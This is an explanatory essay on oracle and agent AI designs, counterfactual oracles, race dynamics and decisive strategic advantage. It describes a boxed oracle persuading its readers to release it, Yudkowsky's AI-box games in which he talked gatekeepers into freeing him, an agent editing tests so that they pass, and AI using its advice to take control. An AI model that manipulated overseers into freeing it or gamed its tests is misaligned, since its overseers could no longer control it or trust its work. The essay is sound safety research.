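# Oracle AI, general agents and the advantage of building advanced AI first

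## Oracles, agents and the first developer's advantage: the terms of the question

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI whose only intended effect on the world comes through its answers to questions. An agent is an AI that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. Suppose the director of a container port wants to cut the time ships spend waiting. An oracle might suggest moving the crane crews' shift change to a slack hour, making lorries book slots and sending small feeder ships to the eastern berth. The director would read the plan, perhaps reject half of it, and give the orders. An agent with access to the port's systems would rewrite the crane schedule, email the haulage firms and reassign the berths itself, and the director would learn of most of these changes afterwards.

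Researchers have argued since at least 2012 over whether oracles or agents are safer to build. That year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a paper on oracles that also warned of a race between developers. The two subjects are connected because a developer whose systems only answer questions may lose business to a competitor whose systems also act. Many people in government and AI companies also believe that whoever builds very capable AI first will gain an economic and military lead that rivals could not undo. If they are right, each month a developer spends on caution gives a rival more chance to gain that lead first.

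### Bostrom's four types

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorts advanced AI into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes for an online reading group, gives his definitions of the first three. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", according to the book's table, which a reader quotes in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*, the following week's notes.

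A genie at the port would clear this week's queue and stop. A sovereign would run the port for as long as it was in charge, and might decide that the channel needed dredging. A tool is ordinary software that computes and displays which berths are free and leaves people to decide what to do.

Bostrom pointed out that the borders between these types are loose. An oracle might be a tool with no goals, or a full rational agent whose only action is to answer. A pocket calculator counts as a superhuman oracle for a very narrow set of questions. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as genies that take only one sort of command. Bostrom also held that each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle, for instance, could write out the design of a sovereign. In his view, the types therefore differ in how people try to control them and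 hardly at all in what they could eventually do. He saw little point in a genie behind heavy physical barriers, because anyone prepared to go that far could instead give the system less access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

Grace suggests that two scales underlie the four names. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts on a set of preferences, and oversight is the degree to which people keep a say in what it does. The port example changes both at once, which is why plan and action look so different there. But the two can vary independently. Grace imagines an unsupervised program that reads scientific papers all day and writes accurate popular books about them, without steering towards any outcome.

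Among the systems of 2026, a plain chatbot, a text box with no connection to anything else, is an oracle as far as its user can tell. Some people consult it as an oracle in nearly the ancient sense. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) discusses users who ask questions such as whether to do a PhD. It distinguishes a reply that gives a verdict from one that supplies facts about PhD programmes and leaves the judgement to the person. Both replies are only text, but the verdict takes over more of the decision.

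A coding agent is closer to a genie. It takes a command, edits files, runs the program and stops when the job is done. Like a genie, it can also carry out a command in a way the person didn't intend. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, security expert Bruce Schneier gives the example of an agent told to make software pass its tests, which might edit the tests. He and his collaborators propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

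A user cannot always tell whether a system is an oracle or an agent. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses the term "agentic oracles" for systems that return a response to the caller, as a simple question-answerer would, but may first split a goal into parts, revise a plan, call outside tools and alter a database. Those that alter anything before answering are agents by the definition at the start of this section, because the answer is no longer their only effect on the world.

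### Interface and motivation

The port's oracle may be misaligned or misused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A misaligned oracle might return a plan that serves an end other than the director's. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to cause harm. If the director is a smuggler, the oracle can work exactly as intended and still be misused, so aligning it with its user does not prevent the harm. Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies*, conceded early on that owners could use oracles for selfish or destructive ends. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the related problem of access, since any real oracle has limited capacity and somebody has to choose whom it serves.

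A misaligned goal can enter through training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones, so it learns to produce more of the outputs that earn reward. If the reward depends on what happens after the answer, such as whether a rater liked it or whether the ships moved faster, training favours answers that produce that result. True answers will often earn reward, but flattering ones may earn more.

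"Oracle" has two meanings that arguments about safety often confuse. An oracle by interface is a system that can only return answers, whatever its goals. An oracle by motivation is a system that its developers have trained to have no preference about the effects of its answers. For example, someone may observe that a system can only return answers, which is a fact about its interface, and conclude that it has no preference about their effects, which would be a fact about its motivation.

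Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, show that the interface alone guarantees little. They assume perfect confinement, so the system can affect the world only through its answers. It must choose one output from o₁ to oₙ or e. Outputs o₁ to oₙ end the episode. Output e tricks or persuades its readers into letting the system out, which earns the highest reward. Any system that maximises reward will therefore choose e. Armstrong and O'Rourke are deliberately pessimistic in assuming that such an answer exists and that release earns the most reward. Their model shows what a confined system with that goal would do, but not how likely a system is to have that goal.

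One of their remedies leaves the channel open and changes the reward. They call it the counterfactual oracle. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, which they call erasures, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits to learn the true value of the quantity in question and scores the forecast against it. On all other occasions people do read the answer, but the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. In symbols,

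R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the true value, o is the forecast, and I_E equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecast equals the expected value of F; the negative squared error, −(F − o)², is a common one. Since reward arrives only where there are no readers, manipulating readers earns nothing. The best strategy is to report what F would be if nobody saw the forecast.

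Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences. Earlier work, as they describe it, tried instead to obtain a disinterested oracle by containing a finished superintelligence. They call a system "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. An ordinary chatbot does not meet that standard, even without tools. Developers commonly tune chatbots on human ratings, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this rewards outputs for their effect on the raters.

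People disagree about whether anyone can build an oracle by motivation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that answering well is already a kind of goal pursuit. Few of the things a system might believe are correct, so some process has to select the correct ones, and that process would do better with more computing power. *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, gives an extreme example: an oracle might answer a hard question more accurately if it first converted all matter outside its box into computing hardware. Bengio and colleagues would reply that predicting what agents do, including agents who grab resources, differs from choosing outputs to influence events. The two sides disagree about whether a powerful enough search for true answers also becomes a search for ways to change the world.

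An indifferent oracle could still give answers that are harmful or even ill defined. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a company whose profit depends partly on the published forecast: it earns 70% of what it would have earned without the forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. If it would have earned 6 and the oracle predicts 6, it earns 4.2 plus 3.6, or 7.8, and the forecast is wrong because people read it. The only forecast that would come true is 10.5. An oracle with no preferences has no basis for choosing between 6 and 10.5, and its designers must decide which counts as the honest answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Bengio's design, discusses this problem as performative prediction. It also acknowledges that even a system that only answers questions can look like an agent acting on the world through its users.

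### An ordinary lead and a decisive one

"First-mover advantage" began as a business term. In his encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, Lieberman defines it as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early, and warns that disadvantages often offset it. In *First Movers Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery trace the benefit to technological leadership, securing scarce assets before rivals do, and buyers' costs of switching to a later brand. Latecomers can free-ride on the pioneer's investments and wait until it is clear what works and what sells. In AI, chips and electricity are scarce, a company that has built its software around one model will be slow to leave it, and a follower can read the leader's papers.

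In AI, the first developer's advantage is whatever a developer gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. Its lead is the time a follower would need to match what the leader can do now. An eight-month lead might be worth billions without changing who holds political power.

Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a newer definition, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Because the newer definition adds duration, a state that could dominate its rivals for only a year would meet Bostrom's definition more easily than this one. Under both definitions, whether an advantage is decisive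 depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

The gap between the two kinds of lead is very large. Commenters on *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another of Grace's posts, considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that even then the team would produce a modest fraction of world output, and that after a thousandfold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a firm that dominant was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize everyone else's. Another commenter objected that a project would not need to match the world economy if it could beat the world's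 armies.

The distinction also determines the meaning of a "race", a competition in which each developer gains by arriving first and can move faster by giving up safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finishing line, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race. A decisive advantage would be that finishing line. Without one, the countries that come second can catch up, and losing is far less frightening. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Durable Lead Assumption" for the belief that an early advantage in AI will turn into a lasting geopolitical edge. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible.

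### Three questions

Any comparison of the safety of oracles and agents has to specify whether a system counts as an oracle because of its interface or its motivation, and whether the feared harm is misalignment or misuse. A design that addresses one of these harms may do nothing to reduce the other.

Grace pointed out in 2014 that a machine that waits for consent needs a person there to give it. Even if that burden is small compared with the catastrophe it averts, it may be too large for closely supervised systems, such as oracles, to compete with autonomous ones. If the neighbouring port's agent reassigns berths every minute, a director who reads each of an oracle's plans before acting on it will lose ships to that port, however good the plans are.

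Whether being first is decisive depends on how long the lead lasts and what the leader can do before others catch up. This also applies to a developer who chooses to build an oracle. Bostrom thought that the ability to make a good oracle would probably also allow its makers to build a generally capable AI. If so, the first developer to have an oracle could soon have a generally capable AI as well.

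## The 2012 oracle proposal and its warning of a race

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom set out the case for oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They wrote that an AI limited to answering questions "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but would still be potentially dangerous.

"Thinking Inside the Box" describes an oracle as a machine that is smarter than people and runs on hardware in one isolated place, called the box. The oracle knows a great deal about the outside world and stays on to answer many questions. It exchanges only text with its users, who can turn it off or reset it. The paper discusses control methods ranging from physical barriers to shaping the machine's motives, and concludes that none was sufficient at the time.

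Armstrong explained in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* why the approach might be worth the trouble anyway. Libertarians, communists, religious movements and neo-Nazis would each want to put their own values into an AI that acts for itself, but they would all describe a safe oracle as an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. He wrote that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is therefore irrelevant to the design. He also argued from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A full statement of anybody's values would be very long, while "stay put and answer accurately" looks short, so a safe oracle should be many orders of magnitude easier to specify. He advised readers not to take this calculation too literally.

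### Accurate answers

The argument works only if "answer accurately" is a short instruction, and the 2012 paper gives reasons to doubt that it is. People have to be able to understand the answer. A complete account of why ships wait at the port might run to a million pages on tides, engine faults and the habits of individual lorry drivers, and the director could learn nothing from it even if it were all true. A one-line answer leaves nearly everything out, and carefully chosen omissions can mislead him without a single false statement. The director needs an answer that gives him a roughly correct picture, and a programmer who wanted to reward that would need some way to measure what the director believes after hearing it.

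The paper also separates predictions from solutions. "How many ships will be waiting on Monday?" calls for a prediction, which somebody can check on Monday by counting the ships. "How do we get rid of the queue?" calls for a solution, and closing the port would be one. The director would reject that answer because he cares about things he didn't mention, such as trade and his staff's jobs. An oracle can leave out such answers only if it has some grasp of what he cares about. Asking for solutions therefore brings back the values that Armstrong hoped to keep out of the design. Hitler and Gandhi would be less likely to agree on how to run a port than on how many ships are waiting.

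Yudkowsky's objection that answering well is already a kind of goal pursuit comes from *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), published four years before the paper. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel any goal at work, but the reply depends on a brain that evolution shaped, a watch that somebody designed and the learned skill of turning one's head to look. A superintelligent oracle would have to decide what to find out, how to reason about it, how to improve its own code and which of countless possible replies to return. Yudkowsky calls this kind of search "optimisation" and measures its power by how small a target it can hit. A powerful optimiser with the goal of answering questions could meet that goal in ways nobody intended. In his example, it might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions that are quick to answer.

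Someone might try to fix this by giving the oracle a second goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky replied that every running computer has other effects. A spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on objects in the next room, and chaotic systems such as the weather can magnify slight disturbances. If the designers attach an infinite penalty to any side effect, every option carries that penalty, so the rule gives the machine no reason to prefer one option to another. He thought an oracle was possible, but that specifying one would take most of the work needed for a fully aligned AI. In a comment under the post, he suggested the name "Friendly Oracle AI", since its builders would still need all of the theory.

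Critics answered with a simpler machine, a program that reads a string of data, evaluates a formula, and outputs a probability for the next symbol. More computing power wouldn't make it act outside that task, just as it doesn't make a chess program physically attack its opponent. This seems right as long as the predictor's outputs don't affect the data it will see later. Once people read its predictions and act on them, the most accurate prediction depends partly on the prediction itself, so a program that searches for accuracy is also searching for self-fulfilling forecasts. The critic who had proposed the predictor accepted this point. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that good answers require a powerful search, but not that the program must search for ways to change the world. That depends on what the designers reward, which both Bengio's later Scientist AI and the counterfactual oracle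 try to change.

### The race to own an oracle

In its third section, *Thinking inside the box* discusses the people who build and run an oracle. The first group to have a superintelligent oracle would gain immense power, even though it only answers questions. The group could ask, for instance, for a weapon design, a trading strategy or the flaws in a rival's computer network. Other groups expect this, so they hurry to build one first. Precautions take time, so the groups that take the fewest are the most likely to win the race.

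Suppose two equally able teams are each three years from a working oracle, and proper containment would take a fourth year. If one team skips the containment, it has an oracle a year before the careful team does. The team with the less secure oracle then holds immense power and has a reason to use it quickly. In 2013, Armstrong and Bostrom returned to this problem with Carl Shulman in a mathematical model.

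People are a weak point even without a race. In five trials, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried, by argument alone, to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. Armstrong reports in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that Yudkowsky succeeded in three, although each gatekeeper would receive $10 for refusing. Five games for small stakes are weak evidence of how trained staff would behave, but Yudkowsky had only human intelligence, and a more intelligent AI might be more persuasive.

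The 2012 paper proposes rules for the oracle's owners, one of which is to publish questions in advance. Outsiders could then object before the oracle answered if the owners planned to ask, for example, how to build a bioweapon or corner the grain market. But a rival that ignores the rule can ask whatever it likes in secret, and can also learn from the published questions what the group that follows it thinks is worth asking.

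Another rule would require a supermajority vote. If nine of twelve trustees must agree to a use of the oracle, any four can block it, which makes it hard for a small faction to use the oracle for its own purposes. The rule offers no protection against a company in another country where one person decides. It also slows down the group that adopts it, especially on contentious questions where speed might matter.

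The owners could also limit themselves to answers that people can check and actions that they can reverse. Armstrong's companion paper describes a way to check answers. The owners ask only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then exhaustively test a random sample of the answers. They must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could guess which answers they would test might be honest only on those. Armstrong suggests that testing a thousand answers would give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, however many questions the owners asked.

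That is right as an estimate of the general error rate. If one answer in 200 were a lie, the chance that a thousand random checks would miss every lie is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But if the oracle lied only once in 10,000 answers, the checks would miss it about nine times in ten, and one well-placed lie might be enough to cause serious harm. The rule also excludes every question that people could never answer on their own. A superintelligent oracle would be most valuable for those questions, so a rival that asks them gets the benefit as well as the risk.

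People may be able to practise judging advice from something much cleverer than themselves. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), including Armstrong, proposed to train two kinds of chess adviser, both far stronger than the player they advise. One kind would be trained to help the player win, and the other to make the player lose by giving deceptively bad advice. The player wouldn't know which kind was advising them. Chess suits this purpose because the worst a bad answer can do is lose the player a game.

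People can also become dependent on an oracle even when each decision is reversible. The director can undo any single change to the berth schedule, but after ten years of following the oracle's schedules, with the old planners retired, he may be unable to do without it. Armstrong warned that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off. Sotala's (2018) *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* describes the same thing inside a company. Officially, the AI only gives advice, as an oracle does, but in practice it runs the company, because its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk a job by going against it.

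Each of these rules makes the group that follows it less dangerous but also slows it down, and none of them binds other groups. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) makes the general point that a cautious team's success in containing its AI may do limited good if another team later sets its own AI free. The rules suit a group only if it is far enough ahead to accept the delay or its rivals have agreed to the same rules.

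### The counterfactual oracle

The rules above govern the oracle's owners, while Armstrong's later work with O'Rourke tries to change the oracle's incentives, particularly the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how an oracle rewarded for the answer most likely to come true, and free to choose its wording, may well choose wording that brings the outcome about. Users often want a prediction to turn out false. Someone who asks which accidents are likely next year, for example, hopes to use the answer to prevent them.

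Armstrong and O'Rourke remove that incentive with the rule given earlier, R = I_E × S(F, o), which pays the oracle only in an erasure. If p is the probability of an erasure, the expected reward for giving the answer o is

p × E[S(F, o) | E],

where E[… | E] means the average over cases in which an erasure happens. An unread answer cannot influence the outcome, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), and the best answer is o = E(F | E).

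Suppose the port's director asks how many ships will be waiting on Monday, and there is a 1-in-100 chance of an erasure. If nobody reads the forecast, the queue is equally likely to be 18 or 22 ships. The score is the negative squared error.

| Forecast | Squared error if 18 wait | Squared error if 22 wait | Average | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.04 |
| 12 | 36 | 100 | 68 | −0.68 |
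| 50 | 1,024 | 784 | 904 | −9.04 |

The oracle's best choice is to forecast 20. A forecast of 50 might keep ships away and change a great deal in the world, but the oracle gains nothing from that. It also gains nothing from a message designed to persuade the director to release it. On an ordinary day the director reads "20", some shipping firms send their vessels elsewhere, and only 12 ships wait, so the forecast turns out false but does what the director wanted.

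Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. These profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast, and a published forecast raised them by the 70%-plus-60% rule described earlier. The network learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because publishing a correct forecast of the unread profit raises the real profit above it. For example, a company due to earn 25 would earn 32.5 once the forecast of 25 was public. The experiment confirms the arithmetic on a toy problem, but it cannot test the claim about manipulation, because a network that small could not have manipulated anybody.

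The design would slow down a developer in a hurry. If one question in a hundred ends in an erasure, the developer gets one piece of training feedback per hundred questions. A competitor who rewards its oracle on every outcome, including those the oracle influenced, gets a hundred. Raising the erasure rate produces more feedback but discards more answers. The feedback is also slow, because a forecast of a share price three months from now takes three months to score.

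Some questions also require expensive work during an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must still give it to patients and record what happens, even though nobody has read the oracle's answer, so that the automatic scorer has a result to score the answer against. The developer also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that this will happen, it will describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that the design was meant to remove. If an urgent forecast is erased, the director therefore has to manage without it.

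A developer can reduce some of these drawbacks by putting many questions into one episode and adding up the scores, and by starting a new oracle as soon as the last one shuts down. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* presents a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model in which the machine works out its answer. No real answer has to be erased, but the result then depends on how well that model represents what would happen without the answer. Under either version, the director learns what will happen if nobody sees the oracle's answer, though he may care more about what will happen once he has acted.

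The second design of Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. The oracle chooses from a list of answers that its designers believe are harmless, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". Suppose the list names five companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week. The reward is (5 − r)/(5 − 1), where r is the chosen company's eventual rank, so choosing the best performer earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. The reward must depend on this question alone, because an oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

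Because people see the answers, predictions can again be self-fulfilling. A tip from a famous oracle could itself raise the share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. The design can handle some requests for solutions, though at extra cost. To ask which research project deserves money, the owners would fund both the oracle's choice and a project chosen at random, then reward the oracle by how much better its choice did.

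The limit on length also puts careful designers at a disadvantage against a rival whose oracle can write out complete blueprints. Choosing among 1,024 answers takes ten bits. If the designers trust only messages of five bits or fewer, they might ask two oracles for half the answer each, but halves that are harmless separately can be harmful together. To be safe, they must verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second, and often nobody can verify half an answer.

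### One oracle or many

Armstrong's observation that everyone wants the same thing from an oracle suggests that the race might be less fierce than the 2012 paper warned. A commenter in a 2011 online discussion drew that conclusion, arguing that everybody else would want to change the values of an AI built to act on its own, but would want a copy of an oracle. Rivals could therefore share the work of making oracles safe, since each would benefit. The commenter also expected that once many parties had oracles, any three-quarters of them could restrain a coalition of the remaining quarter.

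Another participant asked what would happen if a villain requested the design of a virus that kills humanity. The oracle would supply it, since its only goal is to answer correctly. The first commenter replied by comparing the situation to nuclear deterrence. Oracles would warn would-be conquerors that retaliation would leave them nothing to rule, and defenders could use their own oracles to find treatments. The commenter thought a virus that kills everyone would be hard to make if the defenders had more computing power. The commenter conceded that a virus that kills 75% of people might be feasible, but said it would not end the species.

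That is a large concession. Sotala later introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage too small for world domination but large enough to cause a catastrophe, which he defines as ten million deaths or more. Having many oracle holders could prevent any one of them from dominating and still leave each with an advantage of that size. The argument from shared interests also covers only part of the problem. All holders want their own oracles to be accurate and stay in their boxes, so they could share work on misalignment. But their interests conflict over misuse, because none of them wants an enemy's oracle to answer questions about weapons.

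In January 2018, Sotala commented on *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a post that advised people worried about existential risk to concentrate on technical problems and leave political ones alone. Sotala offered oracles as a counterexample. Researchers had spent years studying how to keep an AI confined, or make it want to stay confined, but Sotala argued that even complete success would be useless if other people had reasons to release their own AIs.

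The respondent went further than Sotala, writing that everyone who had made a useful contribution on oracles already saw that letting several organisations keep one for a significant time would be "a world-ending failure". The real research question, he wrote, was whether a group with the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world. Sotala answered that he could find this in none of the papers he knew, including *Thinking inside the box*, whose conclusion he read as suggesting that solving the technical problems might be enough. That is a little unfair to the paper, which does warn of a race, but its rules concern how one oracle's owners should behave and do not deal with a second set of owners.

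The respondent said that these researchers, including Armstrong, meant to use a safe oracle to gain a decisive strategic advantage quickly. According to the respondent, they had not published the plan because no academic journal of the time would have accepted it, and because the public would hear it as a request to let them run the universe. The respondent admitted that the claim was hard to evaluate and cited no document for it. Sotala conceded that the respondent was better placed to know. The exchange is weak evidence of what the researchers privately believed, but it is useful as a statement of the plan. Under that plan, the immense power of the first group, which was the danger in the 2012 warning, would be the means of rescue.

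*An AI-in-a-box success model* openly defends such a plan. It argues that more kinds of AI could be safe as oracles than acting freely, so a safe oracle might be ready in time to compete with unsafe systems. Its operators might then gain a decisive advantage even while taking burdensome precautions.

The problem is that those precautions take time. A counterfactual oracle that forecasts events three months away could complete only two rounds of feedback in six months. A team that expected to lose its monopoly by then would be under great pressure to skip the erasures, or to ask for complete plans and carry them out without checking them. Any group that learned of the plan and did not trust the people behind it would have a strong reason to build advanced AI first.

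Leaving oracles in many hands avoids the need for a monopoly but requires every holder to keep its AI an oracle. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* argues that this requirement would be easier to enforce than a ban on misusing agents, since a rogue employee could remove an agent's restraints with a small change to its code, while turning an oracle into an agent would take new technical work. Sotala doubted whether the holders would want to keep the restriction at all. His first reason was that a firm that only takes advice from its AI is likely to lose to competitors that let AI run their businesses. Some holders might also free an AI because they thought it deserved freedom or because they were losing a war.

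## From chatbots to agents: what competition did to systems that only answer

Sotala's prediction that firms will abandon AI that only gives advice is part of an argument that began in 2012. That year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. One of his complaints was that the institute studied how to make agents safe but seemed to overlook the option of not building them.

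### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky based his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. He described tools and agents as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises its calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, so he expected that they could do the same in a very advanced AI and never write the instruction to act.

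He distinguished this tool from the oracles he had read about, which he understood as agents with their own goals, kept in a box by force. A tool has no goal, so it has no reason to deceive anyone. If it needs more data about the port's tides, it displays a recommendation to collect that data.

Some people had also told Karnofsky that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and get ahead of their rivals. He answered that a programmer greedy enough to release an unsafe agent would also ignore the institute's safety theory, since applying it would slow the project down. In that case, the world would need security measures to stop people from launching such agents. This is a fair reply to the institute, but it doesn't refute the prediction that teams would build agents, because he gave no reason to think that competing teams would settle for tools.

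Yudkowsky replied the same year. He thought the second step, summarising the calculation for the user, seemed harmless but required a search through possible explanations. The program has to predict what the user will believe after each one and then pick one. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions, so any explanation short enough to read leaves most of it out. He also doubted that a planner better than people could be as simple as a route-finder. After researchers proved that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, it took another 15 years to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that could outdo those researchers at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

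Yudkowsky's reply also covered ordinary software, which Karnofsky believed mostly makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer moves data around in memory without its owner's approval, a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that require their input and forget the rest. In his view, developers leave people out wherever human advice isn't worth the effort of getting it, which is most of the time.

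### Speed and learning

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed that point into a prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents would beat tools at learning and at acting, since tools rely on people to act for them and people are slow.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. Suppose a machine takes m minutes to make a plan and a person takes h minutes to check it. The whole process takes m + h minutes, and a faster machine can't bring that below h, so it can make the process at most (m + h)/h times as fast. If the port's planning program and its director each take an hour, even an instant program would only double the pace. An agent that skips the check has no such limit. As machines get faster, the check takes up a larger share of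 the total time, and a competitor gains more by removing it.

Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people's main remaining contribution was preparing openings. But chess suits his argument unusually well, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and nothing off the board matters. The port's director also judges whether a plan serves the right ends, such as his staff's jobs, and removing him to save time would lose that judgement. The argument is therefore strongest for work whose success a machine can measure.

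A less obvious argument is that agents can learn more efficiently because they can experiment. A tool that has only last year's records must use them to estimate the effect of a new shift pattern, while an agent can change one crew's shift this week and observe the result. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts to early results can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer. He admits that the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when it should not act.

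But much of his evidence concerns choices inside the computer, such as which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to calculate and which examples to train on. A system could make all of these choices and still affect the world only through its answers. Only experiments and the use of outside services require the kind of agent that worried Karnofsky. Another critic objected that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a large, fixed body of text, and that agents are a specialised use of the trained model.

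*Tools want to become agents* presents a weaker argument with a similar conclusion. Suppose the director asks a tool for the best plan that uses the port's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it run the port. The director might well agree to this without anyone deceiving him.

### Byrnes's defence

Steven Byrnes answered Gwern in 2019 with *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*. He accepted that people would have an economic incentive to build agents, but he didn't think this made work on oracles pointless. He argued that some unsafe design will always be able to do more than the safe ones. For example, an agent built to limit its side effects will achieve less than one without that limit. Society will therefore have to agree to stop somewhere, and he thought the oracle stage was a good place. Oracles could help people invent things, think through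 decisions and design safer successors.

He also proposed a simple rule that advanced AIs may do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen". An outside auditor would have at least a chance of verifying compliance with that rule, whereas an auditor who had to decide whether an agent's side effects were small enough would face endless arguments about what counts as small.

Sotala replied in the comments that a company that had gained from every previous upgrade would insist the next one was harmless too, especially if a competitor would benefit from its restraint. Another commenter asked about a phone assistant that reports the weather but can also call an ambulance, and Byrnes said he would count it as an agent. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post was old, contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

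### From ChatGPT to coding agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Like any plain chatbot, it had the interface of an oracle, since it could only answer users. Developers then added abilities one at a time, and rivals matched each one within months.

| Step | Early release | Rivals' releases |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | OpenAI's ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, March 2023 |
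| Outside tools | ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | Bard Extensions, September 2023 |
| Reasoning | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | Google, December 2024; DeepSeek, January 2025; Anthropic, February 2025 |
| Control of a browser or computer | Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 |
| Coding agents | Anthropic's Claude Code, February 2025 | OpenAI's Codex, April 2025; Google's Gemini CLI, June 2025 |

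ChatGPT gained users faster than any earlier consumer product. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google had demonstrated its own chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had let only small groups try it. Less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google opened Bard to the public.

Plugins let ChatGPT search the web, run code and use other companies' services, such as restaurant booking. They gave it access to current information and exact arithmetic, but few people used them regularly, and OpenAI withdrew them in 2024. In the month OpenAI announced plugins, a programmer released Auto-GPT, which fed a model's output back to the model so that it would pursue a goal without further instructions. Auto-GPT attracted a great deal of attention, but it mostly got stuck, often repeating the same steps.

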